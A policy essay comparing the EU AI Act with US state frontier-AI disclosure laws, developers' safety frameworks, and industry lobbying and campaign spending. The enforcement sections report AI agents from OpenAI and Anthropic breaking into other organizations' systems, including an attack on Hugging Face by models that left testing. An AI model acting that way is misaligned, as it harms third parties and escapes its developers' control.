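The kinds of companies affected may explain both cases. Rules on hiring and credit software affect thousands of ordinary businesses, many of them local, which can complain to their own legislators. The frontier duties affect a few very large developers, and most of the biggest had already signed the code. Few companies in Europe had much to gain from delaying those duties.

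### The competitiveness argument and its critics

In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi gave what Competition Policy International calls a "dire diagnosis" of Europe's economy. He and Enrico Letta, both former Italian prime ministers, urged the Union to simplify its laws and properly assess their effects before adding new ones. The Union had passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, and some national governments were adding their own requirements. Tech companies were also withholding some services from Europe.

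Others applied the argument to AI directly. Crum cites the legal scholar Asress Gikay, who argued in 2024 that the act would stifle innovation and drive it off the continent. Mok notes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that critics in industry and government, especially in France and Germany, considered the act too heavy a burden on startups and smaller companies.

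The US government also pressed the Union to hold back. According to Crum, American pressure and similar signals from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the act in 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration's criticism of European digital rules grew in 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google. The fine was for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the Union's law on competition in online markets, and was unrelated to AI safety. Trade pressure can still affect an AI law if the two governments negotiate over their digital rules together.

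Supporters of the act have several answers. Competition Policy International argues that the Union's influence depends on how much it imports, not on how fast it grows. The Union takes about 30% of the world's cross-border services imports, and its share has been rising. The same article defends the rules for the most powerful models on the grounds that the G7 countries had already agreed that developers should be open about their models and make them safe, and the act only makes those goals concrete. Crum adds that regulation can help companies, because customers may be more willing to use AI if someone other than the seller vouches for it.

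These answers are strongest for the frontier duties. Draghi's worry about startups hardly applies to models that take 10^25 operations to train, although Europe has at least one developer with ambitions near the frontier, the French company Mistral, which signed the code. The critics have a better case on high-risk uses, because a small company that sells hiring software would bear a much larger burden relative to its size.

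Domestic cost seems to explain the Union's choice of which duties to delay better than pressure from Washington does. If Washington's complaints had been decisive, the Union would have had reason to postpone the duties that fall mostly on American frontier developers. Instead, it kept those and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which worried its own businesses. American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they benefited from the delay too.

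This is only partly a race to the bottom. European governments feared that strict rules would leave their companies behind those in the United States and China. But they were not mainly trying to stop companies from moving away, since the act applies to anyone who sells in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year after the duties began, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers and holding informal compliance talks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine developers that refuse.

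Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries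 of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

Some recipients of the Commission's requests were Chinese, according to the news site Arab48, although no Chinese company had signed the code. The Commission didn't name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had not questioned every developer because it was already in close contact with some (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). The requests do not mean that anyone broke the law, though a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

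In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On November 6, the office asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

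Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents. But the office lacked an overall picture because developers didn't always know what their agents were doing, and it had learned of some cases from the press. The American laws might have produced even less information, since the definitions in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The European list includes "a serious cybersecurity breach", which fits that attack much better.

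### Does the act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and some lawyers argue that the act applies only to models already on the market, which would prevent its use against OpenAI for that attack. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the act.

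The lawyers' argument is reasonable, because the text of the act imposes duties on companies that place models on the market. On the official's reading, a developer can owe duties for a model it never chose to release, but only after the model has escaped. California's law requires a framework to cover the risks of using a model internally, so a developer has to plan for them before anything goes wrong. If a court adopts the narrower reading, Europe's law will not cover models kept internal, although it is stricter than California's.

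Virkkunen says that investigations could follow the requests. No fine or formal finding of a breach had been reported by early December. California's attorney general moved faster and sued OpenAI in November, but under general laws against deception and public nuisance. The Commission will have to rely on the AI Act itself.

### Three forecasts of the act's influence

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the act would spread both through companies and through other governments' laws. They thought companies were especially likely to apply the high-risk rules outside Europe, and estimated that these rules would cover 5% to 15% of the European AI market. That forecast can't be tested yet because the high-risk duties won't start until December 2027.

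Their comments on frontier models came closer to what happened. The draft they studied had no specific rules for these models, but they suggested that lawmakers might add some and that developers might then apply them worldwide. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the European Union, and less likely than China to copy the Union's act. Those predictions have mostly held, though only because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have gone well beyond the act. They also raised the possibility of a California effect, with the state's AI rules shaping federal ones, and the FRONTIER Act now in Congress borrows heavily from California's text.

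Alex Engler expected a smaller global effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He compared regulated goods to items on a conveyor belt, which are cheaper to make to one standard. Software is more flexible. A company that builds separate hiring models for different countries could follow the act only in Europe, while a worldwide platform such as LinkedIn would find it hard to separate European users from the rest.

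Engler also doubted that Europe would set even the product standards alone, since foreign companies and governments help write them. According to Competition Policy International, 81% of the standards set by one of the main European standards bodies are identical to global ones. When a product outside Europe follows such a standard, it is hard to say who influenced whom.

Most of Engler's forecast also concerns high-risk rules that have not yet started. He predicted that most websites would tell visitors worldwide when they are talking to a chatbot, but this could not be tested until the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. He didn't discuss frontier models, which the original proposal had left out. His main conclusion, that Europe would not set a comprehensive world standard by itself, has held so far.

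Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the act to spread and argued that countries copying it would also copy a weakness in how it measures risk. The Union built the act on its product safety laws, which multiply how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. This works for an exploding battery but less well for fundamental rights, because some harms to them can't be put into numbers and others come from many small effects. A hiring system might disadvantage a group only slightly in each decision and still do great damage over a million decisions.

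American states have not copied the act's approach to frontier models, so the side effect has not come about that way. But something similar has happened in the rules that Europe and the states share. The state frontier laws cover only catastrophes, and the European code moved discrimination off its list of mandatory risks. Protection of fundamental rights is the part of the European approach that has spread least to the American frontier laws.

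### Who copied Europe's text?

The same phrase about wildfires appears in both California's and New York's laws, which shows that New York copied California. The evidence that American frontier laws copied Europe is much weaker. The duties overlap, but CSIS attributes this mainly to shared advisers and companies. Besides Bengio, one such adviser is Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that California commissioned after the SB 1047 veto.

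The details also suggest that the state laws were not modeled on Europe's rules. The state laws require publication, while Europe relies on confidential reports to a regulator. Some influence ran from the United States to Europe, since CSIS says the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order became a benchmark for the negotiators of the European act.

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk uses was closer to the European approach, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

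Outside the United States, the clearest parallels are also in rules about how AI is used. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI much like Europe's high-risk one, but its threshold for safety duties on the most powerful models is the American 10^26. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk tiers in December 2024.

This selective borrowing fits Crum's account, which he based partly on the fact that the act sets out procedures and leaves many details open. Mok adds that many governments now want their own AI companies and models, which is another reason to expect less copying than with the GDPR. These governments have more reason to write rules around their own industries than to adopt Europe's.

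## Whether one published safety framework serves every jurisdiction

A state disclosure law can benefit people elsewhere without other legislatures copying it, but only if developers prefer following it everywhere to treating each place differently. Their choice depends on what the law requires, because a published framework is harder to confine to one state than a confidential incident report.

### How a firm chooses

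A developer that sells in a strict market and in laxer ones can follow the strict rule everywhere, follow it only where the law requires, or leave the strict market. If complying in the strict market costs *C*, doing the same elsewhere costs an extra *E*, and keeping two versions costs *D*, then one standard everywhere costs *C* + *E* and two versions cost *C* + *D*. Leaving the strict market costs *R*, the profit the developer would have earned there before paying for compliance.

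The developer takes the cheapest option. It keeps one standard if *E* is less than *D*, and it leaves if *C* + *E* and *C* + *D* both exceed *R*. The carmaker choosing between one version and two followed the same rule, where *E* was the cost of building cleaner cars for states that didn't require them.

The table uses invented numbers for an AI developer that would earn $400 million a year in the strict market. All costs are in millions of dollars a year.

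| Duty | *C*: complying in the strict market | *E*: doing the same elsewhere | *D*: keeping two versions | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | One text everywhere |
| Confidential incident reports | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | Report only where required |
| Yearly audit | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | One audit of the whole company |
| Change made while training the model | 100 | 150 | 1,000 | One model everywhere |

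Using the published framework in other jurisdictions costs nothing extra because anyone can already read it, so spending half a million dollars on a weaker second version would bring almost no benefit.

An incident report costs little to write, but sending it to a government that doesn't require one could lead to a leak or a lawsuit, and those risks account for most of the $3 million. To keep two versions, the company only has to add a line to its procedures listing the authorities it must notify.

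The auditor checks one company-wide framework, so the records are much the same whichever state asked for the audit. Separating the strict state's share would cost more than it saved. The result could reverse if the audit also covered the safeguards on each regional version of a product, because auditing the versions sold elsewhere might cost more than $2 million.

For the last row, suppose a law made developers leave certain biology data out of training. The developer would lose $150 million a year elsewhere because its model would be less useful to researchers. A second training run would cost $1 billion, so the developer would sell the restricted model everywhere, at a total cost of $250 million. If it earned only $200 million in the strict market, it would leave that market.

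The three disclosure duties together cost $10.6 million if the developer makes the cheapest choice on each. On these numbers, no developer would give up a $400 million market to avoid these duties.

A company can even gain by following a strict rule outside the jurisdiction that requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers may see compliance with Europe's rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. They thought the risk management, record-keeping and transparency duties for high-risk systems were particularly likely to spread.

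### Frazier's argument that one model means one rule

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that labs can't afford a separate training run for each state, so a change made for one state reaches everyone. He contrasts this with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A farmer can build new pens to supply Californians, but a second frontier model is "a billion dollar undertaking". People in other states would therefore have to live with rules made by legislators they can't vote for. He concludes that Congress alone should regulate how developers build frontier models, while states regulate how people use them.

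Frazier is describing the California effect and objecting to it. His claim about cost holds for rules that a developer can meet only during training, but developers add many safeguards after training. xAI (2025) lists system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and filters on inputs and outputs among its safeguards, and says it may offer different features to different kinds of users. If a developer could satisfy a state's rule with a filter that cost $5 million to apply only there, *D* would fall from $1 billion to $5 million, well below *E*, and the rest of the country would keep the unfiltered model.

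Disclosure duties do reach the whole country, but not for the reason Frazier gives. Someone in Texas can learn from a framework published for California without getting a different model.

Frazier could answer that disclosure laws affect models indirectly. SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own framework, so a promise there to run certain tests before release could delay a model everywhere. But the developer chose to make that promise. If a duty that applied only in California caused the delay, the developer could release the model elsewhere first.

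Frazier's argument is stronger against SB 1047, which would have required shutdown controls before training began and could have blocked a release. He would also let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts". He doesn't define those contexts, and a duty to publish a framework for every frontier model a company builds may be broader than he has in mind.

### What five developers have published

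None of the five leading American developers appears to have published separate safety frameworks for California and Europe. They have found different ways to make one text serve both.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework it prepares under the European code. It uses the term "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks.

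Legal responsibility for compliance remains divided between OpenAI OpCo LLC, for California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, for the European code. Some promises apply only to models that the EU's act covers, such as the promise to update a model's report when the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Facebook had used the same kind of division when it moved users out of its Irish terms.

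OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the same arrangement. Both companies have two documents, divided by legal status rather than by jurisdiction.

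Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single document whose risk assessment process doesn't distinguish between countries. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, tentatively welcomes this and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate compliance documents. Meta also has one document, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the second version in April as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

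| Developer | Public documents | Laws or codes | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework and separate voluntary policy | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | Not among the risks listed when it announced the framework |
| OpenAI | Compliance framework and separate voluntary policy | SB 53 and the European code | Included, but "exploratory" |
| Google DeepMind | One framework | Covered in the same document | Included |
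| Meta | One framework | None named in the main sections | Not one of its three risk areas |
| xAI | One framework, rewritten in June 2026 | SB 53 in December 2025; the European code in June 2026 | Added in June 2026 |

The last column helps trace European influence, because the code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation and the state laws don't. xAI provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. In December 2025, its framework named California's law and covered malicious use and loss of control. The version that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026) adds harmful manipulation, and a footnote attributes the terminology to the European code. American readers can now see how xAI treats a risk that no American frontier law covers, so the code has had a small Brussels effect. Meta refused to sign the code, and its framework omits harmful manipulation.

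The change has gone less far in practice. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Its promises on manipulation may also be hard to enforce in California, because OpenAI describes the document as its SB 53 framework for catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (short for SB 53's formal name), and that definition doesn't include manipulation.

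Companies handle confidential duties differently, as the table of costs suggests. In its framework, OpenAI promises to report incidents to the appropriate authorities when required by law and to consider whether other outreach is advisable. In its June version, xAI promises reports "when reportable under applicable laws and regulations". In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, but only "as appropriate". None of these promises would give officials in a state without a reporting law the reports that California receives.

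Meta's plans for whistleblowers may be an exception. It is developing a protocol for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, wording close to that of SB 53. The protection would cover all employees who report in good faith. Meta could easily have limited it to California, but the framework doesn't. If Meta carries out the plan, that will be better evidence of a California effect than another published framework, although Meta doesn't name the law as its reason.

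The laws did not create most of these frameworks. Google published its first in May 2024 and had produced three more versions by April 2026. SB 53's transparency reports also resemble documents that companies were already writing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers that already publish the required information in their model cards would count as complying. Before SB 53 passed, a company without a framework could also copy METR's (2025) sample for a hypothetical developer, which METR updated in August 2025, drawing mainly on the European code.

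The laws probably influenced the frameworks' content and timing more. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public framework for three of the companies it assessed.

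### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

A developer can also respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of the market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected Europe's size to persuade most international firms to stay. Firms would be more willing to leave if compliance made products so expensive, or so much worse, that many European customers stopped buying them.

Some technology companies have withheld products from the European Union. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back new AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act, and it released them the following year. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta was also in a dispute with European data protection authorities over training on users' posts.

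Apple objected to a law that could make it open its products to competitors, and Meta's dispute was about training data. Rules like these affect the product itself, so complying with them can cost far more than writing a safety framework. Neither company blamed a duty to publish safety documents, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. The cases are therefore weak evidence that disclosure laws will drive models away.

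Uncertainty could delay a release even if the disclosure duties are cheap. Suppose the developer in the example has worldwide revenue of $20 billion, so a European fine of 3% would be $600 million. A 20% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $120 million. Waiting three months would cost the developer $100 million of its $400 million yearly profit in the strict market, so it would do better to wait if a regulator's guidance in those months would remove the risk. The chance of a fine on a company that publishes an honest framework is surely much lower than 20%, but uncertainty about how regulators will read a new law may raise it.

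### Lowering the standard everywhere at once

The decision rule explains how many versions of its framework a developer writes, but not how demanding they are. A developer with a single framework can weaken it, and the change then applies in every jurisdiction.

Anthropic had promised in its voluntary policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. It also committed to publish Risk Reports and, under certain conditions, to seek outside review of them. Anthropic gave up a limit on development and offered more information, as California did between SB 1047 and SB 53.

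The change was a race to the bottom between companies, and no state lowered its rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company that starts out motivated by safety faces pressure to maximize profit, because it needs money to stay at the frontier. A reasonable defense of the new policy is that if a cautious company pauses and its rivals don't, the most capable models will come from less cautious companies. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the rewrite.

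Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The company changed its scaling policy publicly, but SB 53 probably did not require it to disclose the change. The law's 30-day duty to publish and justify changes applies to a developer's SB 53 framework. Anthropic used a separate compliance framework for this purpose, so a change to the scaling policy alone would not trigger the duty.

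Even if the duty had applied, it would not have stopped the change. A developer has to give a reason, but no official has to accept it. "Our competitors are not pausing" would probably be enough. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish or update a framework as a possible violation, but a developer can avoid a penalty by publishing a weaker version on time. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) reports that the framework has to include the developer's own criteria for updates, so the developer also helps decide when to revise it.

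The GovAI researcher's preference for a single document partly answers this problem. If Anthropic's only framework had contained the promise to pause, SB 53 would have required the company to publish its reasons for dropping the promise, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty if the company had broken the promise before dropping it. But a single document also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the boldest promises. With two documents, a company can make ambitious promises without legal risk, but the public has less assurance that it will keep them.

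xAI changed its only framework, and the result was stricter in some ways and looser in others. The December version set two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. The June version has neither limit. It instead promises that risks will be "acceptable" and mentions risk tiers that it doesn't set out. It also treats cyberattacks as a core risk and plans for theft by state-sponsored hackers, whereas the December version promised protection only against non-state actors.

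The limits may still exist in the unredacted framework that the European code requires signatories to give the AI Office. But the public lost access to them in every country at once, and the June text's sections on those risks include no explanation. Their removal would also leave an Illinois auditor with less to check.

Google's framework could weaken in practice without any change to its text. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival offers a similar model with few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because a criminal can use the rival's model anyway. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would influence the standard for all.

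The frameworks were also weak to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Aviation may be too demanding a standard for a young industry, but the scores suggest that a framework can apply worldwide and still commit a company to little.

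Europe's rules set a firmer limit on how far a company can weaken its commitments. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company can't remove that duty by editing its framework. The Commission can also test a model for itself. If it objected to a weakened framework, the developer might strengthen the public text for readers everywhere, or it could make the stronger promises only in the confidential version it sends to the AI Office, which people outside Europe would never see.

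## Why leading developers support disclosure laws

A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires one. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, and OpenAI has asked Congress to turn the state laws into a national standard. Two years earlier, OpenAI opposed California's first bill. Its reasons for changing position matter because a company can endorse the same bill either to get strict rules or to prevent them.

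### From preemption to reverse federalism

In its August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. It went further in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI action plan. OpenAI offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in return for "relief from the 781 and counting" state AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece that favors preemption. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents would quote that footnote against the executive order that Trump signed three days after the article appeared.

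Congress passed no such act, and OpenAI turned to the states. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which several large states pass matching laws that serve as a national standard until Congress adopts one. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a May 2026 interview, Lehane said he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Companies that disliked California's privacy law had promoted Virginia's milder one, but OpenAI could promote California's AI law, SB 53, because it was already mild enough.

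Accounts differ on whether OpenAI supported SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI once opposed it, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* says the company ultimately endorsed it. Both may be right. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken it. Calvin is not a neutral source, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on the law.

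Calvin also says OpenAI watered down New York's bill by pressing Governor Hochul to follow California. Lehane gave a compatible account from OpenAI's side. He said his team had particular success through governors, and that Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to how a very strict law could reduce what their states earn from AI. This is the most direct testimony for a race to the bottom in either state, since neither governor publicly named a rival, but it is a lobbyist's account of his own influence. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions.

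OpenAI's position in Illinois is harder to explain this way. In April 2026 OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that aligned laws in three states could create "a de facto national direction of travel", according to Dougherty. The next month the company endorsed SB 315, including its yearly audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask for the California and New York text without the audits. He called its earlier lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and thought its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

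### What the June blueprint would do

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, six days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. The company asks Congress to require risk evaluations, published frameworks and transparency reports, yearly outside audits, incident reports, security for model weights, whistleblower protection and penalties for companies that don't comply. Most of these duties were already in at least one of the three state laws.

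Once OpenAI's proposed federal law was in place, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on the protection of young people, electricity, the environment and AI education. This preemption is broader than that in Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act. A state power to shut down a dangerous model could survive Section 9(b), but OpenAI's proposal would preempt it because the power addresses the same risks as the federal law.

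The blueprint would also give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body for AI. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could finish only four evaluations in the time allowed and developers submitted six models, two could be released untested. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, likewise says in its commentary on the blueprint that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity.

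The think tank's larger complaint is that the blueprint spells out preemption in far more detail than the evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors that the federal duties depend on. For instance, it doesn't define "severe risk". If Congress enacted everything at once, state laws could lapse years before the federal system worked. OpenAI's wording puts the federal framework first, but that framework could be "in place" on paper long before anyone was able to run it.

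Six weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, told states to copy the provisions for safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He did not include whistleblower protection, which the blueprint proposes for federal law. He warned against "policy creep", where extra provisions turn matching laws into a patchwork, and "mission creep", where states take on national security risks or highly technical reviews. By July, OpenAI had added the Illinois audit to its standard and was asking states to go no further.

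### Anthropic asks for more, with conditions

Anthropic had to change its position less, since it had cautiously supported SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

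Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions moved closer in October, when both companies wrote to Newsom after he ordered agencies to propose tougher rules. A Russian-language news article, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), reports that both supported outside technical evaluation and wider incident reporting, including cases in which a model bypasses its restrictions or exceeds its authority.

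OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide to stop a model. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, which leaves the decision with the company. Anthropic would let the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once independent reviewers had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. It also wanted evaluators to be paid from a common fund run by the state, so that they would not depend on the companies they examine.

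Anthropic's support had limits too. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it opposes a requirement to build a switch that turns off a whole model, and argues that disabling one agent or cutting off one customer works better. Its preference for courts may also be partly self-protective. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and although the Commerce Department later lifted the order, the experience gave the company good reason to want judges to review such decisions.

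### Google, Meta, xAI and the trade groups

Dougherty names OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the Illinois law but doesn't mention Google, Meta or xAI. Google signed the European code, which Meta refused to sign. When Meta set up a political fund in September 2025, its vice president for public policy, Brian Rice, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (Quartz, 2025).

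xAI is the odd one out. Its owner, Elon Musk, cautiously supported SB 1047, and xAI accepted the European code's safety chapter but not its copyright rules. It also sued to stop Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Its record is fairly consistent if the company minds rules about catastrophic risk less than rules about training data and bias.

Trade groups have been more hostile to state AI laws than the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet objected to the Illinois audits that both companies accepted. CCIA asked governors to veto New York's June bill and Connecticut's SB 5, and it wants Congress to set one national approach. Many of the groups' members will never train a frontier model, so these companies gain little from a settled frontier standard and worry about every state AI law.

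### Money on both sides

AI companies, their executives and investors have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give directly to candidates.

| Group | Main money behind it | Reported spending | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | At least $54 million on the midterms | Light federal rules in place of state ones |
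| Public First | Donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million; Anthropic gave at least $40 million to an affiliated group | Over $63 million on the midterms, by its own count | Stricter rules; no federal override |
| Meta's four super PACs | $65 million from Meta, which took back $25 million | $2.6 million by one of them on California legislative races | State candidates friendly to AI |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million | Moderate Democrats in California |

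Reuters reported the donations to the national groups, except Amodei's, which Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The midterm totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave as individuals. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the affiliated group from using its money on elections, so Anthropic's $40 million shouldn't count toward the $63 million.

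*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports larger figures of $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, but these totals cover all their political giving, mostly to Republicans.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the New York Assembly, who ran for Congress. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost in June. OpenAI had by then supported the final RAISE Act, while its president was funding a campaign against Bores, who had wanted a stronger version. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that such positions are consistent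 if the dispute is over who writes the rules.

The victory over Bores mobilized supporters of AI safety rules, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In November voters elected ten of Public First's 17 candidates and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of those ran in safe seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

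Meta put its money into state races, which are cheaper. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports that its first targets were in Texas and Illinois. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, now the governor-elect, and later returned $3 million to the company. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million across all California state races, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *More moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature* (2026). At least nine Democrats with business backing will take seats in the legislature that considers Newsom's proposals.

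### How a rule can help the companies it burdens

Economists have long had an explanation for why companies ask for regulation. In a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its competitors more. A firm that cuts prices to drive out a rival has to sell at a loss until the rival gives up, but a costly rule can have the same effect without those losses.

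In the same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in regulatory agencies, described the politics of regulation with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers profited from the bans because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays. With AI disclosure laws, safety groups such as Encode are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers.

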